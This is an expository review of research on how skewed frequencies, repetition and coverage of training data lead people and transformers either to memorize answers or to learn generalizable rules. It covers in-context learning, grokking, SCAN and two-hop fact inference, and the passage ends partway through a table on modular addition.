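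The experiment had 72 tokens per suffix, so the Bayesian account predicts roughly the result of the preregistered analysis. This account is harder to reconcile with the urn model, which the researchers say reproduced people's behaviour only when the added preference was on a similar scale to the 72 tokens in each urn. The Bayesian account thus explains a reading of the data in which people had almost no preference, while the urn model explains one in which they had a clear preference. The Bayesian account also predicts a stronger preference after less training, which a new experiment could test.

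### How rules spread and irregular verbs survive

If people do prefer rules that apply to many rare words, extending a rule to new words would help keep it productive. The resulting forms are rare at first, so each one gives the people who hear it one more rare word as evidence for the rule, which would make them more likely to extend it themselves. Pankratz and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop helps maintain long tails in language and may lead speakers to agree on which rules are productive.

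Their experiment tested only individual learners, so it does not show that the loop operates across generations. The proposal also does not explain why skewed distributions are common in language, since eight equally frequent stems would encourage extension too. The researchers expect other causes to contribute, such as the uneven frequency of objects in the world.

Learners mainly regularize rare words, while irregular forms tend to survive among common ones. English speakers hear "was" and "were" often enough to remember them separately. If a rare verb had an irregular past tense, many learners would seldom or never hear it and would apply the regular rule instead. Their children would then hear the regular form.

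In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) simulated this process with chains of neural networks. Over 50 generations, each network learned a language from the previous one and taught it to the next. Meanings and signals were strings of 16 binary digits, and each learner saw signals for only 320 of the 65,536 possible meanings. In a fully regular language, each digit of the signal would express one digit of the meaning.

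When the frequencies of whole meanings followed the Zipf formula with α = 1, the languages became almost entirely regular within about 30 generations. The most common meanings were the slowest to become regular because nearly every learner saw them, so an irregular signal could pass from one generation to the next. Only a few learners in a hundred would see a meaning ranked 1,000th. By the end, even the most common meanings had nearly regular signals.

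The researchers then applied the skew to the individual digits of the meanings. The most active digit was 1 in 50% of cases, and the least active in about 3%. No stable language developed. Learners picked up regular signals for the most active digits but had little reason to express those that were almost always 0. This skew deprived them of the examples they needed to learn the regular system, which rare meanings had depended on when the skew applied to whole meanings.

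## Repetition, variety and rules applied in context

In the suffix experiments, nothing on the screen showed which suffix a familiar noun took, so people had to remember it. In tasks like the vocabulary list, the answer is in view, so a learner can either look it up or memorize it.

How often items repeat affects whether a transformer learns to look up answers in the context or memorizes them. Training on any example can improve the look-up procedure, whichever item the example contains. But once the network answers the common items correctly from memory, those examples produce little error and so barely change the weights. When a few items dominate the data, this can prevent the look-up procedure from developing, because too few examples remain that require it.

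### Bursts of related images

Stephanie Chan and colleagues started this line of work in 2022 by training transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with numerical labels and then a ninth, whose label the network had to predict. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store that label. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight characters belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could also copy the label from the context. A different class also appeared three times, to stop the network from simply choosing the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random, so the context rarely contained the answer.

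One test used two classes that had never appeared in training, with four examples of each in the context and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model could learn the labels only from the context. In the other test, the query came from a trained class that was missing from the context, which left the model to rely on its weights.

Increasing the number of bursty sequences in the training data made the networks better at using the context and worse at recalling labels. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did raising it to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the characters. Fewer repetitions per class do not fully explain the weaker recall, because even after the same number of exposures to each class, networks with 1,600 classes recalled labels less well than those with fewer classes. Networks also relied more on the context when each class had several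 possible labels, or when the characters within a class varied more. Both changes make a stored answer harder to learn or less reliable.

All the classes in these experiments were equally frequent. The skewed data mentioned earlier contained all 12,800 classes. At α = 1, where the skew let networks use both strategies, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the examples, and the other 12,790 make up the remaining 71%. The researchers tested recall on those ten. At α = 3, three classes make up 97% of the examples. The networks never learned the labels of the rare classes at any value of α, so those that could use both strategies had stored the common classes in their weights and could use the context for the rest.

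The kind of network mattered too. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, never learned to use the context when trained on the same data.

### Three steps clockwise

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield adapted this design for people and tested 530 participants. In the first experiment, four groups of 30 practised the task with the ring of images and digits for 150 trials. Nobody told them that the answer was three places clockwise from the matching image, but they saw the correct digit after every response. The groups differed only in how often the central images repeated.

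| α | Appearances of the commonest image | Different images | Trials with an image seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 | 0% |
| 1 | 25 | 66 | 56% |
| 2 | 92 | 14 | 91% |
| 4 | 139 | 3 | 98% |

The last column shows the share of trials that a learner could answer from memory. The clockwise rule is right on every trial in all four groups, so the skew changes only how much a learner gains by finding the rule.

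By the last block of training, people averaged 85.6% correct, and α made no detectable difference. In the tests, however, accuracy on new images fell steeply between α = 0 and α = 4, as described earlier. Over the same range, recall of trained images, tested with no matching image in the ring, rose from 7.3% to 97.4%. Guessing among the ten digits would give 10%. A preregistered replication with 120 new people found the same pattern.

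Other trials put memory and the rule in conflict. A trained image appeared both in the centre and in the ring, but the digit three places clockwise from it in the ring was generally not the one learned for that image. After uniform training, both people and transformers applied the rule. The more skewed their training had been, the more often they gave the remembered digit instead.

The networks trained on far more examples than the people did. They saw 640,000 sequences drawn from 16,384 possible images, so under uniform training each image served as the question about 39 times. But they scored at chance on recall and almost perfectly on new images. Uniform training can therefore favour the rule even when every item repeats, as long as each item is a small share of the training data.

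A transformer that uses the rule does so in two steps. Its first attention layer attaches information about each image to the digit three places later. Its second layer finds the digit whose attached information matches the central image and copies that digit. Researchers call this circuit an induction head.

To test whether people did something similar, the researchers blurred the display and had 40 people uncover small parts of it with the mouse. After uniform training, people uncovered the matching image on 84.5% of test trials with new images and the correct digit on 82.8%. After training with α = 2, the figures were 43.0% and 32.6%. People searched for the image first and then counted to its digit, whereas the transformer linked every image to its digit before searching.

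### Learning both strategies

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found almost no individual transformer that used both strategies, although averages over many networks at α = 1 suggest that one can. Across all values of α, 26.7% of their transformers used only the context and 66.7% used only their weights. The remaining 6.7% beat chance on both tests but used the context poorly, picking one of its seven digits at random. Larger networks, with up to ten layers, specialized in the same way. Five of the 127 people tested did well on both tests.

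The researchers then drew half the central images from a uniform distribution and half from one with α = 2. On this composite distribution, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both tests. All 50 people together averaged 65.6% on new images and 57.4% on recall.

In the composite training, the most common image takes up about 30% of the trials and new images take up at least half. The Zipf formula cannot produce this combination. With α = 1, the most common image takes up 17% of the trials and new images take up 44%. Raising α would make the most common image more frequent but would also reduce the number of new images.

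To measure whether the same person had learned both strategies, the researchers calculated

D = (m_new − 0.1)/0.9 × (m_recall − 0.1)/0.9

where m_new and m_recall are the person's accuracy on the two tests. D is 1 for perfect scores on both and 0 if either score is at chance. It averaged 0.27 after composite training, compared with 0.08 after training with α = 2 and −0.02 after uniform training. The two group averages alone would give 0.33, so some people had probably specialized even with the mixed distribution.

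The order of the trials also affected people's learning. A third experiment presented the two halves of the composite distribution one after the other. People who began with varied images did better on new images than those who began with repeated ones, and both groups recalled trained images equally well. The researchers had predicted this. They suggest that people who begin with repeated images settle on memorizing and have trouble finding the rule later.

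This evidence is moderate. For accuracy on new images, the data were about five times as likely if the two groups differed as if they did not. For D, the data were about equally likely either way. The researchers also tested two schedules that alternated between varied and repeated images, and no other comparison between schedules was significant. Starting with variety beat starting with repetition, but the experiment does not show that it beats alternating between the two.

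Transformers did not benefit from either order. They learned whichever strategy suited the first half of training, then lost it as they learned the other strategy in the second half. This happened even when the skewed half used α = 4, where one image accounts for 92% of the examples.

Other training schedules may help transformers. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), networks that trained on several tasks reliably found generalizing solutions when the curriculum was imbalanced. With a balanced curriculum, networks were less likely to learn from context when every round of training used fresh sequences than when it repeated the same 20,000. The paper suggests that some memorization may help when a network has to recognize which task it is facing.

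### Orders of rank

Russin and colleagues studied a task in which a learner must infer that A ranks above C from the facts that A ranks above B and B ranks above C. In this task, the weights can hold more than pairs of items and answers. A learner can store a rank for each item in its weights and compare the ranks, or it can chain together relations given in the context.

Recalling an order from memory and working it out from relations given in context produce opposite patterns of error. Stored ranks are easier to tell apart when they are far apart, but working out the order of distant items means linking more relations, which gives more opportunities for a mistake. Forty people learned an order of seven images by practising on neighbouring pairs. When they later answered from memory, they were more accurate on pairs that were further apart. When they saw new images along with the relations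 between them, they were less accurate on such pairs. Transformers showed the same reversal. Both people and transformers could answer from memory about pairs they had never practised, so they had learned more than the examples.

To test the effect of skew, the researchers trained transformers on 100 orders of the same items, each marked by its own cue. They trained ten networks at each of 14 levels of skew (α from 0 to 10). As α increased, accuracy on new orders shown in the context fell, and accuracy on trained orders without useful context rose. For α between 2 and 4, the same networks did well on both tests. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with people.

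The researchers gave trained networks further practice on one to ten orders, which either rearranged the same items or each used a separate set. Accuracy from memory fell more steeply with the number of orders when they rearranged the same items and so disagreed with one another. An item that ranks high in one order and low in another has no single rank to store, just as a character with several labels has no single label to store.

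Another experiment supports the idea that success with one strategy can hold back the other. While a network practised a new order, the researchers disabled the parts of it that read the context. The network later did better from memory on pairs it had not practised, and worse on new orders in context. The researchers compare this with an earlier study in which people took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before learning an order. Those people also did better on unpractised pairs, although each group had only 11 people.

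Time to reason affects whether a network follows its memory or the context when the two conflict. When the context reversed a familiar order, networks that had to answer at once mostly followed memory, but they followed the context more when they wrote out intermediate steps. Russin and colleagues also gave large language models reversed facts, such as false rankings of US states by population. Across models and kinds of fact, more reasoning improved agreement with the context in 98 of 110 cases.

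### Why the exponents differ

Both strategies coexisted at α = 1 in the experiments with handwritten characters and at α between 2 and 4 in those with rank orders. In the experiments with the ring of images, hardly any network learned both at any α. The number of types does not explain the difference between the first two sets of experiments, because at α = 2 the ten most common types supply 94% of the examples when there are 12,800 types and 95% when there are 100.

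A more likely reason is that two of the studies always included some sequences that called for each strategy, however skewed the data was. In the character task, 10% of the sequences were random, so the network usually needed its weights to answer them. In the rank task, 10% of the sequences required an immediate answer, which favours stored ranks. The other 90% trained the network to write out steps that followed the relations in the context, even for the most common order. In the ring task, by contrast, the network could always answer either from the context or from a memorized image.

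Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also trained transformers on their own rank task, without written steps. Those networks used the context at α = 0 and their weights at α above 1, as in the ring task. Ranking items therefore does not by itself explain why both strategies persisted at higher values of α.

The amount of training probably matters as well. The rank networks trained on 6.4 million sequences. At α = 4, about 490,000 of these came from orders other than the most common one, ten times as many as a ring network would get from its less common images. The character test was also easier. The researchers compared only the scores of the two labels in the context, so even a weak tendency to copy the right label would count as success. In the ring task, the network had to pick the right label out of ten.

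The studies differ in all these ways at once, so they cannot show which difference matters most. Stephanie Chan and colleagues warned that the best exponent might depend on the training regime. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) tries to reduce the trade-off by changing the network so that the two kinds of learning have separate internal representations.

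### When stored answers overtake the context

*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the trade-off by comparing the errors of two simple predictors. One uses only the question and keeps a separate record for each input, while the other uses only the labels in the context. A gate like the one in ATRIUM combines them, and for each input, training moves the gate towards the predictor that has made smaller errors on it.

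The accuracy of the weights depends on how often the input has occurred. If it has occurred n times, always with the same one of ten labels, a good estimate of that label's probability is (n + ½) / (n + 5), the formula Houghton and Kapatsinski used for verbs with k = ½. The estimate is 25% after one example, 70% after ten and 96% after 100. The weights for a common item therefore become accurate early in training, while those for a rare item may never do so.

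The context predictor does not improve with repetition in the same way. It averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the question. Its formula for similarity is essentially the GCM's, so it is a kind of exemplar model. Irrelevant examples also count towards the average, which limits its accuracy. In one version, the most similar example can have at most 7.4 times the weight of the least similar. If four of the eight labels in the context are wrong, the predictor gives the right answer a probability of at most 88%, and learning in the weights overtakes it after about 30 examples. If only one label is wrong, this takes well over 100 examples.

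If we apply the figure of 30 examples to the 12,800 character classes, uniform training brings all of them to 30 at about the same time, after 384,000 sequences. With α = 1, the most common class reaches 30 after about 300 sequences and the rarest after 3.9 million. Between those points, relying on the weights works better for common classes and relying on the context works better for rare ones. On this account, skew lets the two strategies coexist by spreading the change from one to the other over much more of training. A real network would need more repetitions, because its classes share the same weights.

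The same calculation predicts that in-context learning can fade, because even rare items become familiar with enough training. Some of the 2022 transformers had relied on the context at first and later relied more on their weights. Bryan Chan and colleagues tested the prediction with five common and five rare classes, varying the size of the training set from 64 examples to about a million. As the training set grew, transformers stopped using the context, first for the common classes and later for the rare ones. Increasing the number of rare classes to 95 delayed the change. Adding a lot of noise to the inputs prevented it, because answers from the weights were no longer reliable.

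These tests gave familiar items new labels in the context, so they resemble the conflict trials with the ring. A network that fails them relies on its memory for familiar items, but it might still be able to use the context when an item is new. The 2022 tests used new characters, so they are better evidence that a network has lost the ability to learn from context. The theory also does not explain why in-context learning sometimes fades when both predictors could be equally accurate, and the paper leaves that question open.

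The researchers found a similar effect in Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions and answers about where people live, including one that placed Kaitlyn in Kingston. They then wrote in a prompt that Kaitlyn lives in the imaginary city of Kjheergg and asked where she lives. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the city it had memorized.

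### How many tasks are enough

Repetition cannot be the whole explanation. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on tasks in which a hidden set of weights turned a list of numbers into a single number. Each sequence gave several examples from one task, and the network had to predict the result for a new list. All the tasks were equally frequent, but the number of tasks varied.

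When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved as if it were identifying which training task the examples came from, and it failed on new tasks. Above a threshold of about 2,900 tasks, it learned much as it would with an unlimited supply of tasks and could solve new tasks. Its answers came close to those of ridge regression, a standard method that fits the hidden weights to the examples while keeping them small.

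Training used 128 million sequences in all, so at the threshold number of tasks, each task appeared about 44,000 times, yet the network still generalized. Training four times as long gave similar results for the same number of tasks. A learner that stored each task separately would have had more than enough repetitions to memorize them, so the number of tasks must matter for some reason other than its effect on how often each one repeats.

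A specialized learner knows which tasks to expect, so it can identify one from very few examples. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, describes a proof by Azizian and Hasan that the choice of training tasks involves a trade-off between coping with a changed distribution and learning from few examples.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, showed that the range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. Each task was a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space, and training used only points within a certain angle of a fixed one. Networks trained on a narrow range beat the usual general method when the context was short, but failed on tasks outside that range. When the angle was about 120 degrees or more, networks did well on the whole sphere.

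In ten dimensions, however, a range of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the networks had to generalize to only the remaining 6% or so. The researchers then varied both the number of tasks and their range across 480 networks. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range could solve new tasks within that range, and those trained on many tasks from a wide range could solve new tasks anywhere.

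### A race and a limit on capacity

Gibson, Cui and Reddy, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds with different causes. Their networks learned to predict random processes with ten states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The memorizing and generalizing strategies described earlier both work best when they use how often one state follows another. Each also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs, which makes four phases in all. Every network began by generalizing in the cruder way.

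The first threshold, at about 94 processes, results from competition between two strategies: memorizing the processes and counting what follows each state. Memorizing takes longer when there are more processes, but the counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many there are. Whichever strategy develops faster reduces the error that the other could learn from. Near the threshold, some networks formed the counting circuit quickly and others never formed it, even though they differed only in their random starting weights.

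Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing the formation of the counting circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold, and by speeding up memorization, which raised it about tenfold. They sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the process it was shown.

The second threshold, at about 7,000 processes, seems to reflect how many the network can store. Between the two thresholds, networks generalize first and memorize later. The time before they memorize grows roughly as (7,000 − K)^(−2), where K is the number of processes, so it would be about 36 times as long with 6,000 processes as with 1,000. Above 7,000, generalization should last indefinitely. The researchers estimated this threshold by extrapolating from finite training runs. A different method, based on the share of processes that a network eventually memorizes, gave an estimate nearer 5,000.

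### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, accounts for both the effect of task diversity and the fading of generalization with a single equation. One of its tasks uses urns filled with balls in different proportions. Suppose training included only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and a new urn yields 60 red balls in 100 draws. A memorizing predictor treats the new urn as the first one and gives red a probability of 80%, while a generalizing predictor estimates the probability from the draws, at about 60%.

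The memorizing predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, because it has to include every training urn. Wurgaft and colleagues weigh these two properties against each other:

log odds of memorizing = γ · T^(1−a) · ΔL − ΔK

T is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorizer's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex the memorizer is. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity from the compressed size of its code and data. They fitted three parameters to the networks' behaviour: γ, a and a constant that scales complexity.

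Early in training, complexity dominates and the network generalizes. As training goes on, evidence for the better-fitting predictor accumulates, and the network may change to memorizing. The two are equally likely when

T = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−a))

If a is 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity, ΔK, makes generalization last four times as long. More tasks increase ΔK and reduce ΔL, because a memorizer with many tasks to choose from makes predictions close to the generalizer's. The duration of generalization should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments confirmed this. With only three fitted constants for each setting, the equation closely matched the networks' answers across urns, regression and classification.

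Raventós and colleagues held that above the threshold, where a network is trained on many tasks, more training brings it ever closer to the generalizing solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found instead that such networks slowly drift towards memorization, although the time needed could approach infinity if the memorizing and generalizing predictors became nearly indistinguishable.

Widening the layers between the attention steps also made networks memorize at levels of task diversity where narrower ones had generalized, as if they were penalized less for complexity. But every task in these experiments was equally frequent. The equation describes how the number of tasks affects whether a network memorizes or generalizes, and it would need a separate term for each task's frequency to describe the effect of uneven frequencies.

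## Coverage of combinations and systematic generalization

When the context holds nothing but the question, a network needs either a stored answer or a procedure for producing one.

Addition modulo 97 illustrates the difference between learning a rule and storing examples. To add two numbers from 0 to 96, find their ordinary sum and subtract 97 if it is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 makes 13. There are 97 × 97, or 9,409, ordered pairs of numbers to add. A network trained on 30% of them could store those 2,823 answers in a table, but the table would not contain the other 6,586. In such experiments every training pair occurs equally often, so researchers can vary coverage without making some examples more frequent than others.

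### Learning the rule long after memorizing

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular addition and other operations on pairs of symbols. The inputs represented each number as an unrelated symbol, with nothing to indicate that 61 follows 60, so the networks had to learn the structure from the equations. In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 updates. It showed little sign of generalizing until 100,000 updates and needed close to a million to do as well on the held-out problems. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

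The delay between learning the training problems and generalizing to held-out ones depended on coverage. In a task that combined rearrangements of five objects, when training included about 25 to 30% of the possible combinations, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out problems rose more or less together.

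Operations that give the same result in either order, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar operations that do not. A network that ignores order can answer 50 + 60 from 60 + 50, which reduces the 9,409 sums to 4,753. But networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalized in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table, so high coverage does not guarantee that a network finds a rule.

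### A clock with 97 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113 after training on 30% of the table. The same method works for 97. Imagine a clock with 97 hours. The network converts each number into an angle, adds the two angles and checks which hour the result points to. It gives each candidate answer c the score

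score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 97)

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k, which set how fast the hand turns. For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 97, so every cosine is 1. If the network used only k = 1, it could barely tell 13 from 14 as the answer to 60 + 50, because 14 would score 0.998. Faster hands separate neighbouring answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 on its 113-hour clock. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores −2.

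To check that the network relied on this rule, the researchers removed parts of its output. The loss became much larger when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they kept only those five.

They then tracked both solutions through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized. The clock circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy rose suddenly only after that, as the network lost its memorized answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive the measures used to track such solutions from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages, and that Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

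### Why more data favours the rule

By the time the clock circuit forms, the network already answers every training sum correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it changes because the rule is cheaper. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + α · ½ · (size of the weights)²

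The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gives the right answers can still lower its prediction loss by giving them more confidently, which requires larger weights. The more efficient of two solutions reaches the same confidence with smaller weights.

Memorizing takes more resources with every sum added to the training set, while the clock procedure takes the same amount for 500 sums as for 5,000. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size, and the rule more efficient above it. The delay arises because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes.

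Varma and colleagues separately measured how large the weights must be for memorizing and for the clock procedure. They trained some networks on random answers, which follow no rule, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the clock procedure. As the training set grew, memorizing needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the clock procedure did not.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had learned. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on only some of them. When the remaining set was small enough, accuracy on the removed sums fell to almost zero, even though all the remaining sums followed the rule. This "ungrokking" began at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, as predicted.

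Near the critical size, a network might learn a mixture of the two solutions. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy, 83% in one example. The researchers estimate that the critical size is somewhat below 1,500 sums, or less than 12% of the table. For the 97 table, 12% would be about 1,100 sums, although the critical size may not grow in proportion to the table.

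In the urn task described earlier, more training could favor memorization over the rule, because memorizing fit the training urns better. In modular addition, memorization and the rule both fit the training sums perfectly, so which one the network learns depends on how efficient each is.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. The division network that took a million updates was trained without it, although Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularization. Varma and colleagues suspect that the training procedure itself also favours efficient solutions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) instead explain grokking by how training and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Varma and colleagues consider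 this compatible with their theory, since very large initial weights would delay learning the rule. They expect less abrupt changes in realistic tasks, where many partial solutions lie between a lookup table and a rule.

### A verb that never appears in combination

The sums left out of these training sets were chosen at random, so even when training covers only 30% of the table, each number still comes first in about 29 training sums and second in about 29 others. Removing nearly all the combinations that contain one particular item is a much harder test.

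In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested systematic generalization with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a series of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on different subsets of the commands, with 100,000 total presentations each time, and tested them on commands outside the training subset.

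| Commands in training | Accuracy on new commands |
|---|---|
| Random 1% | about 5% |
| Random 2% | about 54% |
| Random 4% | about 93% |
| Random 80% | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other commands in full | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other commands in full | 1.2% |
| The same, plus 8 combinations with "jump" | 38.3% |
| The same, plus 16 combinations | 77.8% |
| The same, plus 32 combinations | 88.4% |

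The training set without combinations of "jump" still contained about 63% of all commands, yet even the best network failed almost completely on the rest. With a random 4% of commands, a network reached 93% accuracy. A random selection covers the parts well. Even at 2%, every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in training, either alone or within a longer command, so the network mainly had to join familiar pieces. But "jump twice", like the green circle in the partial-exposure test, combined parts that had never occurred together in training.

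Repetition did not make up for the missing combinations, even though "jump" by itself supplied about 10% of the training examples. Lake and Baroni found the same in a small translation experiment. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" to a set of English sentences with French translations, but the network translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" correctly. It got all eight right for "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions.

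The network could handle "turn left" in new combinations, even though the phrase occurred only by itself in training, because other commands used the same action. "Walk left", for example, also requires a left turn, so the network learned how that action combines with others. The action JUMP occurred only in the command "jump". The network's representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any of them.

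*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that success on SCAN does not necessarily show strong generalization. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) compares several ways of splitting SCAN into training and test sets and finds that accuracy depends strongly on how much the combinations in the test set differ from those in training.

### More verbs and changing meanings

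Many researchers responded to SCAN by designing special networks. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), for example, reports substantial gains over other recurrent networks. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues instead kept standard networks and changed the training data.

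Only three other verbs in SCAN, "walk", "run" and "look", behave like "jump". Patel and colleagues added invented verbs that combined in the same way, without enlarging the training set. "Jump" still occurred only once, by itself. As the number of verbs grew, both transformers and recurrent networks came to generalize almost perfectly. Transformers could do this with as few as 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original training set. The representation of "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, which may be why the networks treated it the same way.

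The examples had to be spread over enough verbs. Networks generalized well when the number of examples per verb rose gradually from the rarest verb to the most common. They had trouble generalizing when 10% of the verbs had 500 combinations each, 30% had ten and the rest had one. In a vocabulary of 100 verbs, that distribution would draw 93% of the combinations from the ten most common verbs. Adding a verb to the vocabulary helped little unless the training data included it in several combinations. Skew hurts here because it leaves most verbs with too few combinations, but uneven sampling of skills can have a different effect when coverage is complete.

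Larger networks did worse on "jump" when there were few verbs, although they answered a random selection of commands almost perfectly. Adding verbs made them less likely to overfit, but further training on narrower data could destroy this benefit. A transformer trained first on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data generalized very poorly if all its weights could change, but almost perfectly if only the layers that represent the words and actions could change. As in ungrokking, the later training had removed a procedure the network already had.

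*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on combinations of visual concepts that were missing from training. Adding more images of the combinations already in training was not enough to fix this, but a wider range of concept values improved generalization even when the dataset stayed the same size.

In their first paper on SCAN, Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many tasks with similar rules, so that it would have to discover what the tasks have in common. They developed this idea into meta-learning for compositionality, which trains a network on a constantly changing stream of tasks, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They compared the resulting networks with people and concluded that networks can be as systematic as humans when training optimizes them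 for it.

*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes how an earlier version of meta-learning handled SCAN. Each task shuffled the meanings of the four verbs, which allows 24 assignments, and gave the network some examples to learn them from. "Jump" might mean WALK in one task and LOOK in the next, so storing a verb's meaning in the weights is useless. Words like "twice" and "around" work the same way in every task, so how they work is worth storing.

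Meta-learning still needs coverage, but the variety comes from many tasks rather than from many verbs within one task. In tasks where another verb means JUMP, the network can practise that action in combinations, which is the kind of support that made "turn left" easy.

### Facts in two steps

Coverage also affects whether a network can combine facts it has stored. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a person can infer when Barack's wife was born. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented facts. They created up to several thousand entities, each with 20 facts linking it to other entities, and trained transformers on all these facts and some of the two-step inferences. The networks had to answer directly, without writing down the entity that connects the two facts.

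With 2,000 entities, there were 40,000 atomic facts. The researchers kept 5% of them out of every training inference. In one run, the network had learned its training data after about 14,000 updates, but by then it got at most 9.2% of new inferences right. After around 50 times as many updates, it was almost perfect on new inferences from facts that had been used in other inferences during training.

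The speed of generalization depended on φ, the number of inferred facts in training for every atomic fact. Each fact available for inferences leads to about 19 others, so φ could be at most about 19, and φ/19 is roughly the share of possible inferences included in training. The run just described had φ = 7.2, or 38% coverage. At φ = 18, or 95% coverage, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new inferences before it had finished learning the training data. Enlarging the dataset by adding entities, while keeping φ the same, had no real effect on how the networks generalized.

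This seems to conflict with the idea of a critical dataset size, and Wang and colleagues propose replacing it with a critical data distribution. But the same reasoning about cost explains both results. If there are A atomic facts, a network that memorizes everything has to store

A + φA = (1 + φ)A

facts, while one that combines facts has to store at most 2A, for reasons explained below. Memorizing is therefore at least (1 + φ)/2 times as expensive, or 4.1 times at φ = 7.2 and 9.5 times at φ = 18, and A cancels out. In modular addition, extra training sums always fill in more of the same table, so dataset size and coverage rise together. New entities, by contrast, bring facts that even a network using the rule has to store.

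The networks never learned to apply the rule to facts that appeared in no training inference. Accuracy on inferences from two such facts was still zero after 2 million updates. The researchers changed activity inside the network and found that the lower layers retrieve the first fact and the upper layers the second. A transformer's layers do not share weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used as a second step. Nothing in training pushes them to store a fact that is never used that way.

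The same design succeeded when the network had to compare two entities, for example by age. The network could retrieve both facts at once in its lower layers, where all the atomic facts were available, and it generalized to facts that had never appeared in a comparison.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a later finding that networks can combine two facts if the first was never used in a training inference, but not if the second was never used in one. The paper's own remedy, presenting atomic facts in the position where the network would process a second step, allowed the rule to transfer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training a network to write out the intermediate entity produced nearly 100% accuracy even when neither fact had been used in a training inference. A network that reuses its layers in a loop, and writes nothing out, did better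 than a standard one but was not perfect.

Larger networks in the 2024 experiments learned in fewer updates but still failed on the same inferences. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that earlier research on large language models had also found a drop in accuracy from one-step to two-step questions that did not disappear as models grew.

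### How far substitution can reach

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate which missing combinations a learner could work out by substitution alone. Suppose a learner must add three numbers modulo 97 but knows nothing about addition. Its training set contains only the six sums with numerical answers in this table.

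| First two numbers | Add 5 | Add 20 | Add 40 | Add 70 | Add 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50 | covered | 33 | covered | not covered | covered |
| 6, 7 | 18 | 33 | 53 | not covered | covered |
| 1, 12 | 18 | covered | covered | not covered | 6 |

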